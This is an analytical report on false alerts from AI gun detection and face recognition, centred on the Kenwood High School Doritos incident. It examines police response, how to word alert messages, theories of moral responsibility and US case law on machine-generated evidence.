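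**Requiring a different kind of evidence** would address that problem. Before anyone seeks an arrest, a rule could require at least one fact that doesn't depend on how the suspect looks, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or proof that she was in the state. According to Lipps's lawsuit, West Fargo and state policies already forbid officers to rely exclusively on face recognition, but that wording could still allow them to rely on a match plus a detective's own look at the same face.

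The equivalent for a gun alert is a call to someone who can see the person or knows what is happening in the building. A teacher in Oviedo could have said that it was a fancy-dress day and that the boy in camouflage played the clarinet. The call might take half a minute, and the school could lock its doors in the meantime if the image looked threatening enough.

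## What responders do with an alert

Calling somebody who knows the building helps only if the police act on the answer. At Kenwood High School, three officials correctly cancelled an alert about a student 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, but police still drew their guns on him.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools. The 6:30 and 7:21 entries come from the students' legal complaint, as described by IBTimes UK, and no court has tested them.

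| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6:30 p.m. | The four students are waiting outside after practice |
| 7:04 | Omnilert's alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
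| 7:21 | A dispatcher sends officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

According to the complaint, at least six police cars came, and officers ordered the boys to their knees and handcuffed them. PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school* reports that officers noticed the Doritos bag in a bin about three minutes after detaining the students. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that he had put the empty bag in his pocket and that the police found nothing else. In both accounts, he was no longer holding the bag shown in the picture when the police arrived.

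CBS News Baltimore places the cancellation after the search. The district places it earlier, and its timeline is more believable because the district had no obvious reason to invent a detail that makes the armed response harder to excuse.

### How "may have" became "with a weapon"

The software flagged part of an image as resembling a gun. Its confidence score was 90%, according to the complaint. A reviewer at Omnilert agreed and forwarded the image. Principal Kate Smith later told families that the school had been alerted that someone on the grounds may have had a weapon, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. But the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

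The word "may" had disappeared between the principal's phone and the patrol car. This can happen without anyone lying, because people shorten messages when they are in a hurry. The message also sounded more credible as it was passed on. The precinct heard about the weapon from a police officer, who had heard about it from a principal, and a dispatcher would normally believe either of them. But neither had seen a gun, and both were passing on the same camera image.

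Suppose an alert has a 1% chance of showing a real gun, and reviewers cancel 99% of false alarms and 5% of real alerts. If they cancel this alert, the chance of a gun falls to about one in 2,000. Now suppose the precinct doesn't know about the cancellation. It treats the principal and the school officer as independent witnesses, and each one's report multiplies the odds of a gun by ten. The precinct would then put the chance at about 50%. Under the hypothetical values used earlier, an armed response made sense above 4.8%, so the precinct would reasonably send armed officers even though the reviewers would reasonably send nobody.

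The information was also out of date. The alert was 13 minutes old when the principal reported it and 19 minutes old when the first officer arrived, enough time for someone to walk a mile. The students were still there only because they were waiting for a ride. If Allen had left, the officers might have stopped another teenager who looked like him.

### Where the accounts differ

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated after receiving several complaints, including one that the software targeted students of color, and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general found that the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, not the blue bag. He was holding an "unidentified item" that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket.

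Omnilert blamed the alert on the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. Its spokesman, Blake Mitchell, said that most people would still think the image showed a gun even if they knew it didn't. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. The Baltimore Banner reports that Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge for themselves. If the inspector general is right about the hand, a phone or a set of keys held in the same way might also have triggered the alert, and teaching the software to recognise bags of chips wouldn't solve the problem.

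The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, reasoning that it focuses on a moving object and doesn't consider race or gender. That describes what the software looks for, but doesn't establish that false alarms are equally common for every group. Face recognition software doesn't need to consider race either, yet in the National Physical Laboratory's tests it falsely matched Black people more often at low thresholds. The district could settle this by comparing false-alarm rates between groups across its thousands of past alerts. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which no test of the software could answer.

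People also disagree about whether the principal knew the reviewers had cancelled the alert. She told the inspector general that she opened the link in the text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. She then tried to contact safety staff and spoke to the police. She noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that someone using a phone could miss the cancellation text by zooming in on the student's hand.

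The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says instead that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News. Omnilert told the station that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation. That is compatible with the principal's account, since she could have received the text without reading it.

If the principal missed the cancellation, the district needs to make cancellations harder to miss, but if she saw it and disagreed, the district needs a rule about who can reopen an alert. Doing both would be sensible, because another principal could make either mistake.

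The police said that officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That defence is reasonable if officers had only the words "suspicious person with a weapon", but weaker if they also had the picture. Len Kamdang, another lawyer for the students, told Kelleher (*AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*) that all the officers had photos of one of the boys holding the chips. Engel says they failed to review the picture before drawing their guns. Reviewing it might not have stopped them, though, because Omnilert's reviewer had looked at it and approved the alert.

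### A correct decision that controlled nothing

The district's reviewers quickly corrected a mistake that both the software and the vendor's staff had made. One of the three reviewers worked for the police department, so at least one person in the department knew the alert was false before any officer set out.

The failure was in controlling the response. Superintendent Myriam Rogers told CBS News that a person has to verify a threat before emergency personnel receive the information and go to the school. But verification controlled only the official route, and ten of the 15 people who had already received the alert worked for the police. The district reports that nobody took further action in the Omnilert system after the cancellation, so the rest of the response happened outside it.

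According to the complaint, the principal sent the school officer a screenshot of the alert. A screenshot doesn't change when reviewers cancel an alert, so the alert still looks active to whoever receives it. WMAR-2 News reported that the inspector general found the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. This makes it harder to correct a mistake after it has left the school.

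Sending alerts to fewer people would probably prevent more mistakes like the one at Kenwood than training the recipients would. Suppose the district had 2,000 alerts, each sent to 12 people besides the three who decided, and that Kenwood was the only time one of the 12 called the police about a cancelled alert. The recipients would then have made that mistake once in 24,000 opportunities, or once in 2,400 if nine similar mistakes went unreported. It is difficult to train people to do much better than that. Sending each alert to three extra people instead of 12 would remove three-quarters of the opportunities.

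Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, sends alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, the district's director of school safety, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that restricting who sees alerts can prevent miscommunication. His team reviews an alert before involving the police. In most cases he can send the principal a picture, ask who the student is and contact the parents if needed, such as when the child was playing with a toy weapon.

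Stoddard says the district has had no false positives. If he is counting only unnecessary police responses, that could be true even if the system has sent alerts about toys. Baltimore County's spokeswoman pointed out that her district has many more students, so Charles County's record doesn't prove that its method would work as well in Baltimore County.

There is a good argument for telling the principal immediately. She is near the danger, can order people indoors and may notice if the reviewers have cancelled an alert about a real gun. If she sees a gun in person, she should call 911 at once, because that is new evidence. If she has only the picture the reviewers saw, she should ask them to look again. The district could let her lock the doors in the meantime, but not call the police on the basis of a cancelled alert alone.

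### Retraining and the alarm at Parkville

The inspector general recommended that the district's safety office review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that executive staff and the police train on the procedures twice a year. Investigators had heard that administrators received in-person training before the system went live, but they couldn't verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. According to the report, there were only a few meetings about the system and no individual training.

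The procedure seems to have been unclear. The district's spokeswoman, Gboyinde Onijala, first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school officer, but later clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. If she had to correct her explanation after days of attention, a principal could easily misunderstand the protocol too.

The district now tells administrators to take concerns to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The police agreed to remind school officers of their after-hours procedures. The district also says it retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and will adopt the inspector general's recommendations.

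A rule telling principals whom to call is useful, but the Kenwood principal says she tried to reach safety staff. The rule needs to include a phone number that someone answers whenever the cameras are running, including during evening football practice.

At about 5 p.m. on 7 November 2025, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, in the same county as Kenwood. It came 18 days after the Kenwood incident and two days after a staff safety meeting. Police moved students while they searched the building, found no weapon, and let the students resume their activities (Hoodline, *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security*, 2025). The principal told families that police had ordered the search "out of an abundance of caution" (Gwilliam, *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun*, 2025).

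Parkville may not have repeated the Kenwood failure. Hoodline doesn't report whether the district's reviewers had validated the alert, and police may have had good reason to search. Either way, as Hoodline describes it, the response was much less dangerous for any one student. Searching a building disrupts everyone in it for a while, whereas at Kenwood officers confronted particular teenagers they believed were armed.

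Maryland is also conducting a two-year study of how to detect deadly weapons in public middle and high schools and report them rapidly to the police, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). The Kenwood incident is a reason to pay equal attention to the speed of corrections, because getting alerts to the police faster would make a false one more dangerous if the cancellation still went out as a text message that people could miss.

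### What officers do when they expect a gun

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested how a dispatcher's message affects an officer's decision to shoot. The participants were 306 active officers from 18 agencies (Inlander, *Study*). They were volunteers, mostly male patrol officers with an average of 11 years on the job (Police1, *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*).

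Each officer stood in front of a screen with a laser pistol and heard a dispatcher describe a possible trespass by a man looking in the windows of a house. About a third heard nothing more. Taylor randomly assigned the others to hear an update that the man appeared either to be holding a gun or to be talking on a cellphone.

All the officers then saw a video of a man facing them with a hand in his jacket pocket. About half saw him quickly pull out a phone and point it at them as if to film, while the rest saw him pull out a handgun. The University of Colorado Denver's *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) gives the results for the officers who saw the phone.

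| Update from the dispatcher | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| He appeared to be holding a gun | 62% |
| He appeared to be talking on a cellphone | 6% |

A dispatcher's false report of a gun more than doubled the rate at which officers mistakenly shot the man, while a correct report of a phone cut it by nearly four-fifths. When he drew a real gun, every officer shot him regardless of the dispatcher's report.

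Because Taylor assigned the messages at random, the difference probably came from the message and not from differences between the officers. Its size is less certain because only about 50 officers in each group would have seen the phone. The gap of 34 percentage points between the first two rows could plausibly be from about 16 to 52 points.

The 62% applies to one simulated scenario in which a man suddenly points something at an officer. It is not the chance that police will shoot an unarmed person after a false alert, because most people don't do that and officers on the street can also take cover, step back or shout a warning. At Kenwood nobody fired, but a teenager waiting for a ride may well reach into his pocket for a phone. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that one officer thanked the boys for not running away and said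 that running "would have been a real problem".

Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias, in which people interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe. But some of the effect may be reasonable, because if dispatchers' reports of guns are usually right, an officer should take a sudden movement more seriously after hearing such a report. Taylor's experiment can't easily separate the two explanations, because officers had no reason to think that the dispatcher might be wrong.

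A false AI alert is particularly dangerous when the dispatcher doesn't tell officers that it came from a camera. Officers learn how far to trust reports of guns from years of calls, most of which presumably come from people who saw something. If they don't know that a report came from a camera, they have no reason to trust it less.

Officers are also unlikely to correct for the effect themselves. When Taylor asked them afterwards why they had or hadn't shot, they often mentioned how the man took the object out of his pocket, but none mentioned the dispatcher, according to Inlander. A police inquiry that relied on officers' explanations could therefore miss the influence of a false alert.

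The man in Taylor's video was white. *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming* (Forepaugh, 2020), a preliminary simulator study at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found that the threat in the dispatch message affected officers' decisions more than the suspect's race did. Together, the two studies suggest that a false report of a gun is dangerous for people of any race, but neither shows that race had no effect at Kenwood, where it could have influenced an earlier decision, such as whether to call the police.

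### Why officers can't ignore the report

An officer who hears that someone has a gun has to prepare for the report to be true. Don Mihalek, a former Secret Service agent, said in WRTV's *Study says info police get impacts use of force* that officers typically start thinking through the worst-case scenario. Most camera alerts are false, but an officer who assumes that a real one is false could be killed.

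Officers who arrive and see no gun can't rule one out, because the person may have hidden it. An innocent student can't easily show from a distance that they are unarmed, which helps explain why officers search people even when they see nothing that looks like a weapon.

Taylor writes that it is unrealistic to expect dispatchers to withhold a report of a weapon, and perhaps unreasonable to expect officers to disregard it. He advises using tactics that give officers more time where possible. In the same article, William Lewinski of the Force Science Institute, which trains police, recommends keeping a distance and using cover.

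Those tactics let responders take the report seriously without treating it as proven. At Kenwood, nobody had reported shots, threats or a fight. The first officer could have watched the four boys from behind a car while the dispatcher called the district's safety office, where staff had cancelled the alert 17 minutes earlier. Even a one-minute delay could have been deadly if somebody had been shooting, but with no sign of violence, a minute of watching would probably have done little harm.

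### What a good alert message contains

The officers who went to Kenwood needed to know more than that somebody had a weapon. A better message, with an invented location and description, might have read:

> "Camera software reported a possible gun at 7:04 outside the gym. One remote reviewer thought it looked like a gun. Nobody at the school has seen one, and there are no reports of shots or threats. The boy is wearing a grey hoodie. His picture is on your screen. Check with school safety before you approach him."

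A dispatcher could read this aloud in under half a minute. According to the complaint, four minutes passed between the principal's report and the dispatch, so there was time for it. In an attack, the dispatcher should give the location first and add the rest while officers are driving.

The image in an alert helps officers find the right person and compare the object with what they see. They need the whole frame as well as a close-up, since clothing and surroundings may be more informative than an enlarged hand. The time and the camera's location should be stamped on the picture, so that anyone who receives a forwarded copy can tell how old it is.

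An alert that includes who verified it and how is more informative than one marked only "verified". A remote reviewer's quick look at a still is much weaker evidence than a teacher's report of seeing the gun. Naming the original source also helps a dispatcher notice when three callers are describing the same picture.

**What remains unknown** should include whether the object is real, whether the person still has it and whether anyone has seen them threaten somebody. The message should state these unknowns without reassuring officers. According to Police1, Taylor informally observed that officers who expected a phone fired much later when the man drew a gun. An officer who hears "probably a bag of chips" could react too slowly if it is a gun. "Nobody has confirmed a gun" is safer because it gives officers a reason to check without telling them there is no danger.

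A cancellation has to reach everyone who got the alert, including people who received it from somebody else. The sender can't know who has a screenshot, so the alert should carry a reference number and a link to a page that always shows its current status. When reviewers cancel the alert, the word "cancelled" should cover the picture and stay visible when someone zooms in. The system should ask each recipient to acknowledge the cancellation, and it should phone anyone who doesn't.

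The emergency call centre should receive the cancellation even if nobody has asked it to send police. At Kenwood, the centre would have had the cancellation on record for 11 minutes when the principal contacted the school officer, so a dispatcher could have made the status check that the Lawyers' Committee recommends. If officers are already on their way, the dispatcher has to announce the cancellation by radio and get a reply from each car.

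In November 2026, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That is the right aim, but it needs exceptions because reviewers sometimes dismiss real threats. New evidence, such as a student's report of seeing the gun, should reopen the case. The new message should include what has changed and the earlier cancellation.

None of this has experimental support like that behind Taylor's results. Police could test it by running another group of officers through his simulator and telling them that camera software has reported a possible gun and that nobody has confirmed it. If that wording cut mistaken shootings from 62% to 45%, a trial with about 135 officers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial should also measure how quickly officers fire when the man draws a real gun, since a message that protects people holding phones could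 put officers at greater risk.

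## Who answers for a wrong alert

Clearer messages might prevent future mistakes, but someone still has to answer for a mistake that has already happened. After police handcuffed Taki Allen at Kenwood High School, his grandfather said that "people have to be held accountable", according to Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. He didn't say which of the many people involved he meant.

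Answering for an error can mean four things. One is causing it. A person causes an error if it wouldn't have happened without them. By that test Omnilert's reviewer, the principal, the school officer and the dispatcher all caused the armed response, and so did the coach who gave Allen the Doritos. Nobody blames the coach, because blame requires a fault, such as carelessness, that the person could have avoided.

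Legal liability means a court can order somebody to pay or to change what they do. It doesn't always follow blame. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's careless mistake at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, while a careless police officer may be immune. The duty to explain is separate from both liability and blame. The school district owes Allen an account of what happened even if everyone involved behaved well, because it chose to watch him with this software and he had no say.

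### "The system worked as designed"

After the incident, Omnilert told CNN that "the process functioned as intended". The superintendent told CBS News that the program "did what it was supposed to do", and the police called their response appropriate given the information they had. Together these statements amount to an argument that nobody was at fault:

1. The software's error was within its specification.
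2. A human made the decision.
3. The human acted reasonably on what was known.
4. So nobody is to blame.

The first premise is probably true. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, quotes Omnilert's description of a system built to flag anything that resembles a gun so that a person can evaluate it. Such a system will sometimes flag harmless objects, such as a bag of chips.

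Keeping to a specification is a good defence only if the specification was sensible for the way people would use the product. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. Staff can easily check 12 pictures, so the threshold may have been a reasonable choice. But whoever accepts that many false alerts has to make sure they very rarely lead to an armed response. Buyers may also have expected fewer false alerts. The New Republic quotes an Omnilert claim that the system "distinguishes guns from inert objects such as cell phones, hand tools, common office objects".

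The second premise is true of every step after the detection. But Omnilert counts human reviewers as part of its system when it describes the system's accuracy. Simpson reports the company's claim that human validation nearly eliminates false positives. If Omnilert takes credit for the errors its reviewers remove, it must also accept that its system approved a picture of a bag of chips.

The district's staff were the last check and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, so Omnilert can fairly say the process reached the right answer. The company told CBS News Baltimore that its involvement ended when staff marked the event as resolved. Neither point explains why the principal could still treat the alert as live ten minutes later.

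The third premise leaves out who knew what. A police sergeant had helped cancel the alert, so someone in the department knew it was no longer active, while the officers in the cars apparently didn't. Each person may have acted reasonably on what they knew. But people also have some duty to check what they easily can, and the principal could have asked whether the alert was still active.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. If everybody followed a procedure and police still pointed guns at four teenagers, the people who wrote the procedure may be at fault.

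### Gaps, many hands and crumple zones

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the usual rule that the maker or operator of a machine answers for it because they can predict and control what it does. He argued that a machine that learns can come to behave in ways its maker couldn't have predicted and its operator can't control. Blaming either of them would be unjust, and blaming the machine makes no sense. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

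Matthias's argument fits gun detectors only loosely. Anybody with the district's records could have predicted that the software would flag several harmless objects that day, though not that it would flag Allen's hand at 7:04 that evening. People can plan for a known error rate without foreseeing each error, as hospitals and airlines do. The argument has more force for a vision-language model that invents an event nobody thought to test for. Even then, the operator knows that such inventions happen and can decide which actions the model's messages may trigger.

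The problem of many hands can arise without machines. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued that individuals are still responsible for what they contributed if they could have acted otherwise and weren't excusably ignorant. At Kenwood, that would mean judging the reviewer, the principal, the school officer and the dispatcher separately. Probably several of them made small mistakes, but none made a mistake that seems as serious as the result.

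In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take too much of the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator is the person closest to the accident but has only limited control over the system. Her examples include the control room staff at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

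Several parties could be held responsible for a wrongful arrest based on face recognition. In Reno, Nevada, an officer named Jager arrested a man named Killinger after a false match. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager took full responsibility when he testified in January 2026 and agreed that the match had needed corroboration. Killinger's lawyers argue that the failure was systemic.

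In Florida, a man named Dillon sued after Jacksonville Beach police arrested him based on a facial recognition comparison supplied by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the sheriff's office blames the officers who used the result and points to an agreement that required them to attend training.

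The person closest to a wrong alert can still be at fault, however. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, their chief called the detective's work "clearly sloppy". Williams's lawyers quote the remark in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) and allege that the detective didn't do even a rudimentary investigation. If they are right, he had the time and the power to catch the error, so he wasn't much of a "crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little control over. A useful test is whether another competent person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake.

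The Kenwood principal's responsibility is harder to judge. Public Justice (2025), an advocacy group, wrote that the security office followed protocol and that she "independently" contacted the school officer. By that account, only she departed from protocol. But the inspector general found that someone reading the alert on a phone could miss the cancellation, so another principal might well have done the same.

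Her messages afterwards have made her easier to blame. The students allege that when the school officer told her it was a bag of chips, she replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking", according to IBTimes UK. The reply is callous, but we can infer little from it about her decision to report the alert. "Thanks for checking" even slightly supports her account, since someone who knew staff had already cleared the alert would have had less reason to want a check.

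### The case for ordinary negligence

One answer to all three worries is that the law already deals with accidents involving complicated machines and many people. To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them harm as a result. The claim depends on the defendant's conduct rather than the software's output, so a court can ask whether the people who chose the threshold, wrote the protocol and ran the training each took reasonable care.

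Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm.

Suppose a district's cancelled alerts lead to one armed response every two years, and each does $200,000 of harm on average, counting the small chance that an officer shoots someone. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. If a complete cancellation notice would prevent half of these responses, it is worth up to $50,000 a year. A district that could have had one for $10,000 but went without it was negligent, whether or not the software worked as specified.

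Following normal practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them. By the same reasoning, a vendor can't escape liability just because its competitors also let people forward screenshots of cancelled alerts.

This view is largely right about gun detectors but too optimistic about what happens in practice. Suppose each wrongful stop does $50,000 of harm, and only one victim in ten sues and wins. The defendants then pay an average of $5,000 per stop, so a district that applied Hand's formula only to its own costs would take far fewer precautions than a judge who counted the full harm would require. Many victims won't sue, because someone who spent 20 minutes in handcuffs without a physical injury may win less than the case costs.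 Public bodies and police officers also have immunities that private companies lack. The resulting gap in accountability has more to do with the cost of suing and with immunity than with unpredictable machines.

### How US courts treat a machine's output

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police need reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, to stop someone briefly, and probable cause, which is higher, to arrest them. Courts have had to decide how far a computer's output can count toward meeting either standard.

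On the night of 30 March 2009, a number-plate reader on a San Francisco patrol car misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7. The plate it reported was on the wanted list but belonged to a grey GMC truck, and Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. The officers in the patrol car couldn't read the blurred photograph and already had a suspect in custody, so they reported the match by radio.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim saw Green's Lexus pass. He knew that the wanted plate belonged to a truck. He stopped behind Green at a red light with a clear view of her plate but never read all of it. At least four officers then pointed guns at her. Kim handcuffed her while she knelt, and the officers searched her and the car before anybody checked the right plate.

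A trial judge ruled for the city, reasoning that Kim could assume his colleagues had checked the plate. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Denise Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014). The court noted, and the city didn't dispute, that an unconfirmed match doesn't by itself justify a stop. Officers may generally rely on what colleagues tell them, but nobody had told Kim that they had checked the plate, and the city had no policy on whose job it was to check. The court left it to a jury to decide whether Kim had acted reasonably.

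The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took the ruling as notice to police that an alert without human verification isn't enough to pull someone over. That reading is fair, though the city had conceded the point and the court never decided whether Kim had violated Green's rights.

The court considered the guns and handcuffs separately. Sessions wrote that police may use such intrusive methods in a stop only in special circumstances, such as when a suspect resists, when police have information that the suspect is armed, or when a violent crime has just happened. None of these applied to Green.

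A gun alert differs from a stolen-car alert because it gives officers information that the suspect is armed, so even a false alarm helps to justify the force that follows. The Kenwood officers are therefore in a stronger position than Kim was, and *Green* isn't binding on Maryland courts anyway.

An older Supreme Court case helps the students more. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers saw three young men there, searched the one in the plaid shirt and found a gun. The justices unanimously held the search illegal, because an accurate description of someone's clothes doesn't show that the caller knew about a gun, and they declined to make an exception for reports of firearms. An Omnilert alert includes a picture and comes from a known source, so it is better evidence than an anonymous call. The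 Court also suggested that officials may need less evidence for protective searches in places such as schools.

In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court considered an arrest based on a faulty record. An Alabama investigator asked a neighbouring county whether there was a warrant for Bennie Herring. The clerk's computer showed one, so officers arrested him and found drugs and a gun. The warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier, but nobody had updated the database. The clerk discovered the error within about 15 minutes, after officers had already arrested and searched Herring.

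The justices voted five to four to allow prosecutors to use the evidence. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that excluding evidence makes sense only to deter deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or sometimes recurring or systemic negligence, and that one clerical error didn't qualify. He added that it might be reckless for officers to rely on a system with proven systemic errors.

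That remark matters for AI alerts because a vendor's logs can show how often the alerts are wrong. But *Herring* was about evidence at a criminal trial, and excluding evidence does not help an innocent person from whom police seized nothing. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent raised a related concern, the problem of many hands in a county records office. She expected the arresting officer to be immune and the department not to be liable for its employees' negligence, and thought it might be impossible to find out who had made the error.

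In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a police stop that followed gunshot alerts from ShotSpotter. An officer in Peoria, Illinois, had responded to the alerts before dawn and stopped the only car he saw leaving the area. The court relied on the alerts along with other facts, including 911 calls, the hour and how quickly the officer had arrived. The judges doubted that a single alert would have been enough by itself, but they did not decide the question.

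Wrong face matches have led to more settlements than court rulings, and settlements don't create rules that other courts have to follow. Detroit paid a wrongly accused man $300,000 in 2024, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, a Georgia man who spent nearly a week in jail (Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*).

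When a judge did rule on a wrongful arrest claim, the plaintiff lost. Detroit police arrested a woman named Woodruff for a carjacking after face recognition pointed to her and the victim picked her photograph from a line-up. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Judge Judith Levy found the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the suit against the officer who prepared the warrant. Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer hadn't been immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled her out. The lawyer said he would appeal.

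The line-up in the Florida case was probably decisive, but it is weak evidence. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* argues that a witness is likely to pick the software's lookalike out of a set of random fillers. The detective's comparison in the Lipps case is weak for the same reason. The Florida suit also alleges that police left important facts out of their warrant application. A restaurant employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived five hours away.

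The most promising basis for a claim may be that officers withheld facts from a judge. In a case from Woodbridge, New Jersey, the ACLU (2024) argued that officers who knowingly or recklessly mislead a judge should lose qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. It also argued that the town was liable for failing to train its officers.

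Officers may also have to answer for a wrongful arrest if they ignore obvious differences between the suspect and the person they arrest. A federal judge denied immunity to Florida deputies who arrested a woman by mistake, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), a law firm that represents her. The deputies had plenty of time to check her identity and allegedly ignored visible differences between her and the person in the warrant. The case did not involve AI, but a detective who compares a face match with a photograph could make the same mistake.

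### The Kenwood lawsuit

The four students sued in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026. They claim unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment, negligence and gross negligence. Engel also mentioned products liability, the law on defective products, in WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The students want compensatory and punitive damages, and an order stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. The middle column below lists allegations that no court has tested, and the last column simplifies what the students would probably have to prove.

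| Defendant | What the students allege | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert | It designed, sold and monitored faulty technology | A safer design or a more careful review was practical, and its absence led to the police response despite the cancellation |
| Board of Education | It used the system with poor training and no reliable way to make sure people saw cancellations | A reasonable district would have done more, and doing so would probably have prevented the call |
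| Catherine Smith, the principal | She didn't acknowledge the cancellation or check the alert's status, and sent the old picture to the school officer | She was careless or, for gross negligence, recklessly disregarded the danger to the students |
| Baltimore County and its police | They trained and supervised officers badly | For the federal constitutional claims, a policy or custom caused the violation, and not just one officer's mistake |
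| Individual officers | They relied on an alert they knew to be unreliable and didn't look closely at the picture | They lacked legal grounds for the stop or used excessive force, and immunity doesn't protect them |

Eric Knox, the district's executive director of school safety, is also a defendant, although he was one of the three people who correctly cancelled the alert. The students presumably hold him responsible for the training and protocols, since someone who makes the right decision about an alert can still be at fault for how the system worked.

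The negligence claim against the school board looks the most straightforward, because the inspector general had already found little training and a cancellation notice that people could miss. Omnilert will probably argue that its part ended with the cancellation and that the principal's call was a separate cause. The students can answer that a designer should expect somebody to miss a cancellation. A lot may depend on who chose to send alerts to so many people. Omnilert advertises that customers can decide how it verifies and routes alerts, which helps buyers but could also shift the blame for a bad choice to the district.

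The claim that officers knew the alerts were unreliable is harder to judge. The students allege that one officer said "It's the Omnilert" after the searches, and that another told them "AI is not the best". These remarks could hurt the officers' defence if they knew before drawing their guns that the report came from Omnilert, but they are much weaker evidence if the officers worked it out only when they found no gun.

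The students also rely on a false-positive rate of more than 99%, based on the inspector general's finding that fewer than 1% of alerts required a police response. That rate applies to the alerts that reach the district's staff. At 12 alerts a day, staff would pass on no more than about one every eight school days. The officers would know Omnilert mainly from those alerts, and a much larger share of them might be real. To show that the officers should have known better, the students need the record of calls that reached patrol cars.

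### When the system misses a weapon

People injured in an attack can sue over a missed weapon, but they have to prove what would have happened if the system had worked. The student stabbed in Utica, New York, sued the city, the school district, Evolv and a contractor, according to Undark. The attacker had carried the knife through Evolv's scanners, so the victim can point to the moment when an alert should have come. This is harder to show in Antonyous Henin's suit over the Antioch shooting, because Omnilert denies that any camera running its software had the gun in view.

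A school may not have to screen people at all. *NJ School Board Not Liable for Boy's Shooting at Football Game* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a school district was not liable after someone fatally shot a ten-year-old boy at a high school game that had no metal detector. Other states may decide such cases differently. Under a general rule of American negligence law, someone who undertakes to protect others can become liable for doing it carelessly if that increases the danger or if people relied on the protection. A school that replaces bag searches with a poor scanner could therefore face a stronger claim than one that never searched anybody, which suggests an incentive not to screen.

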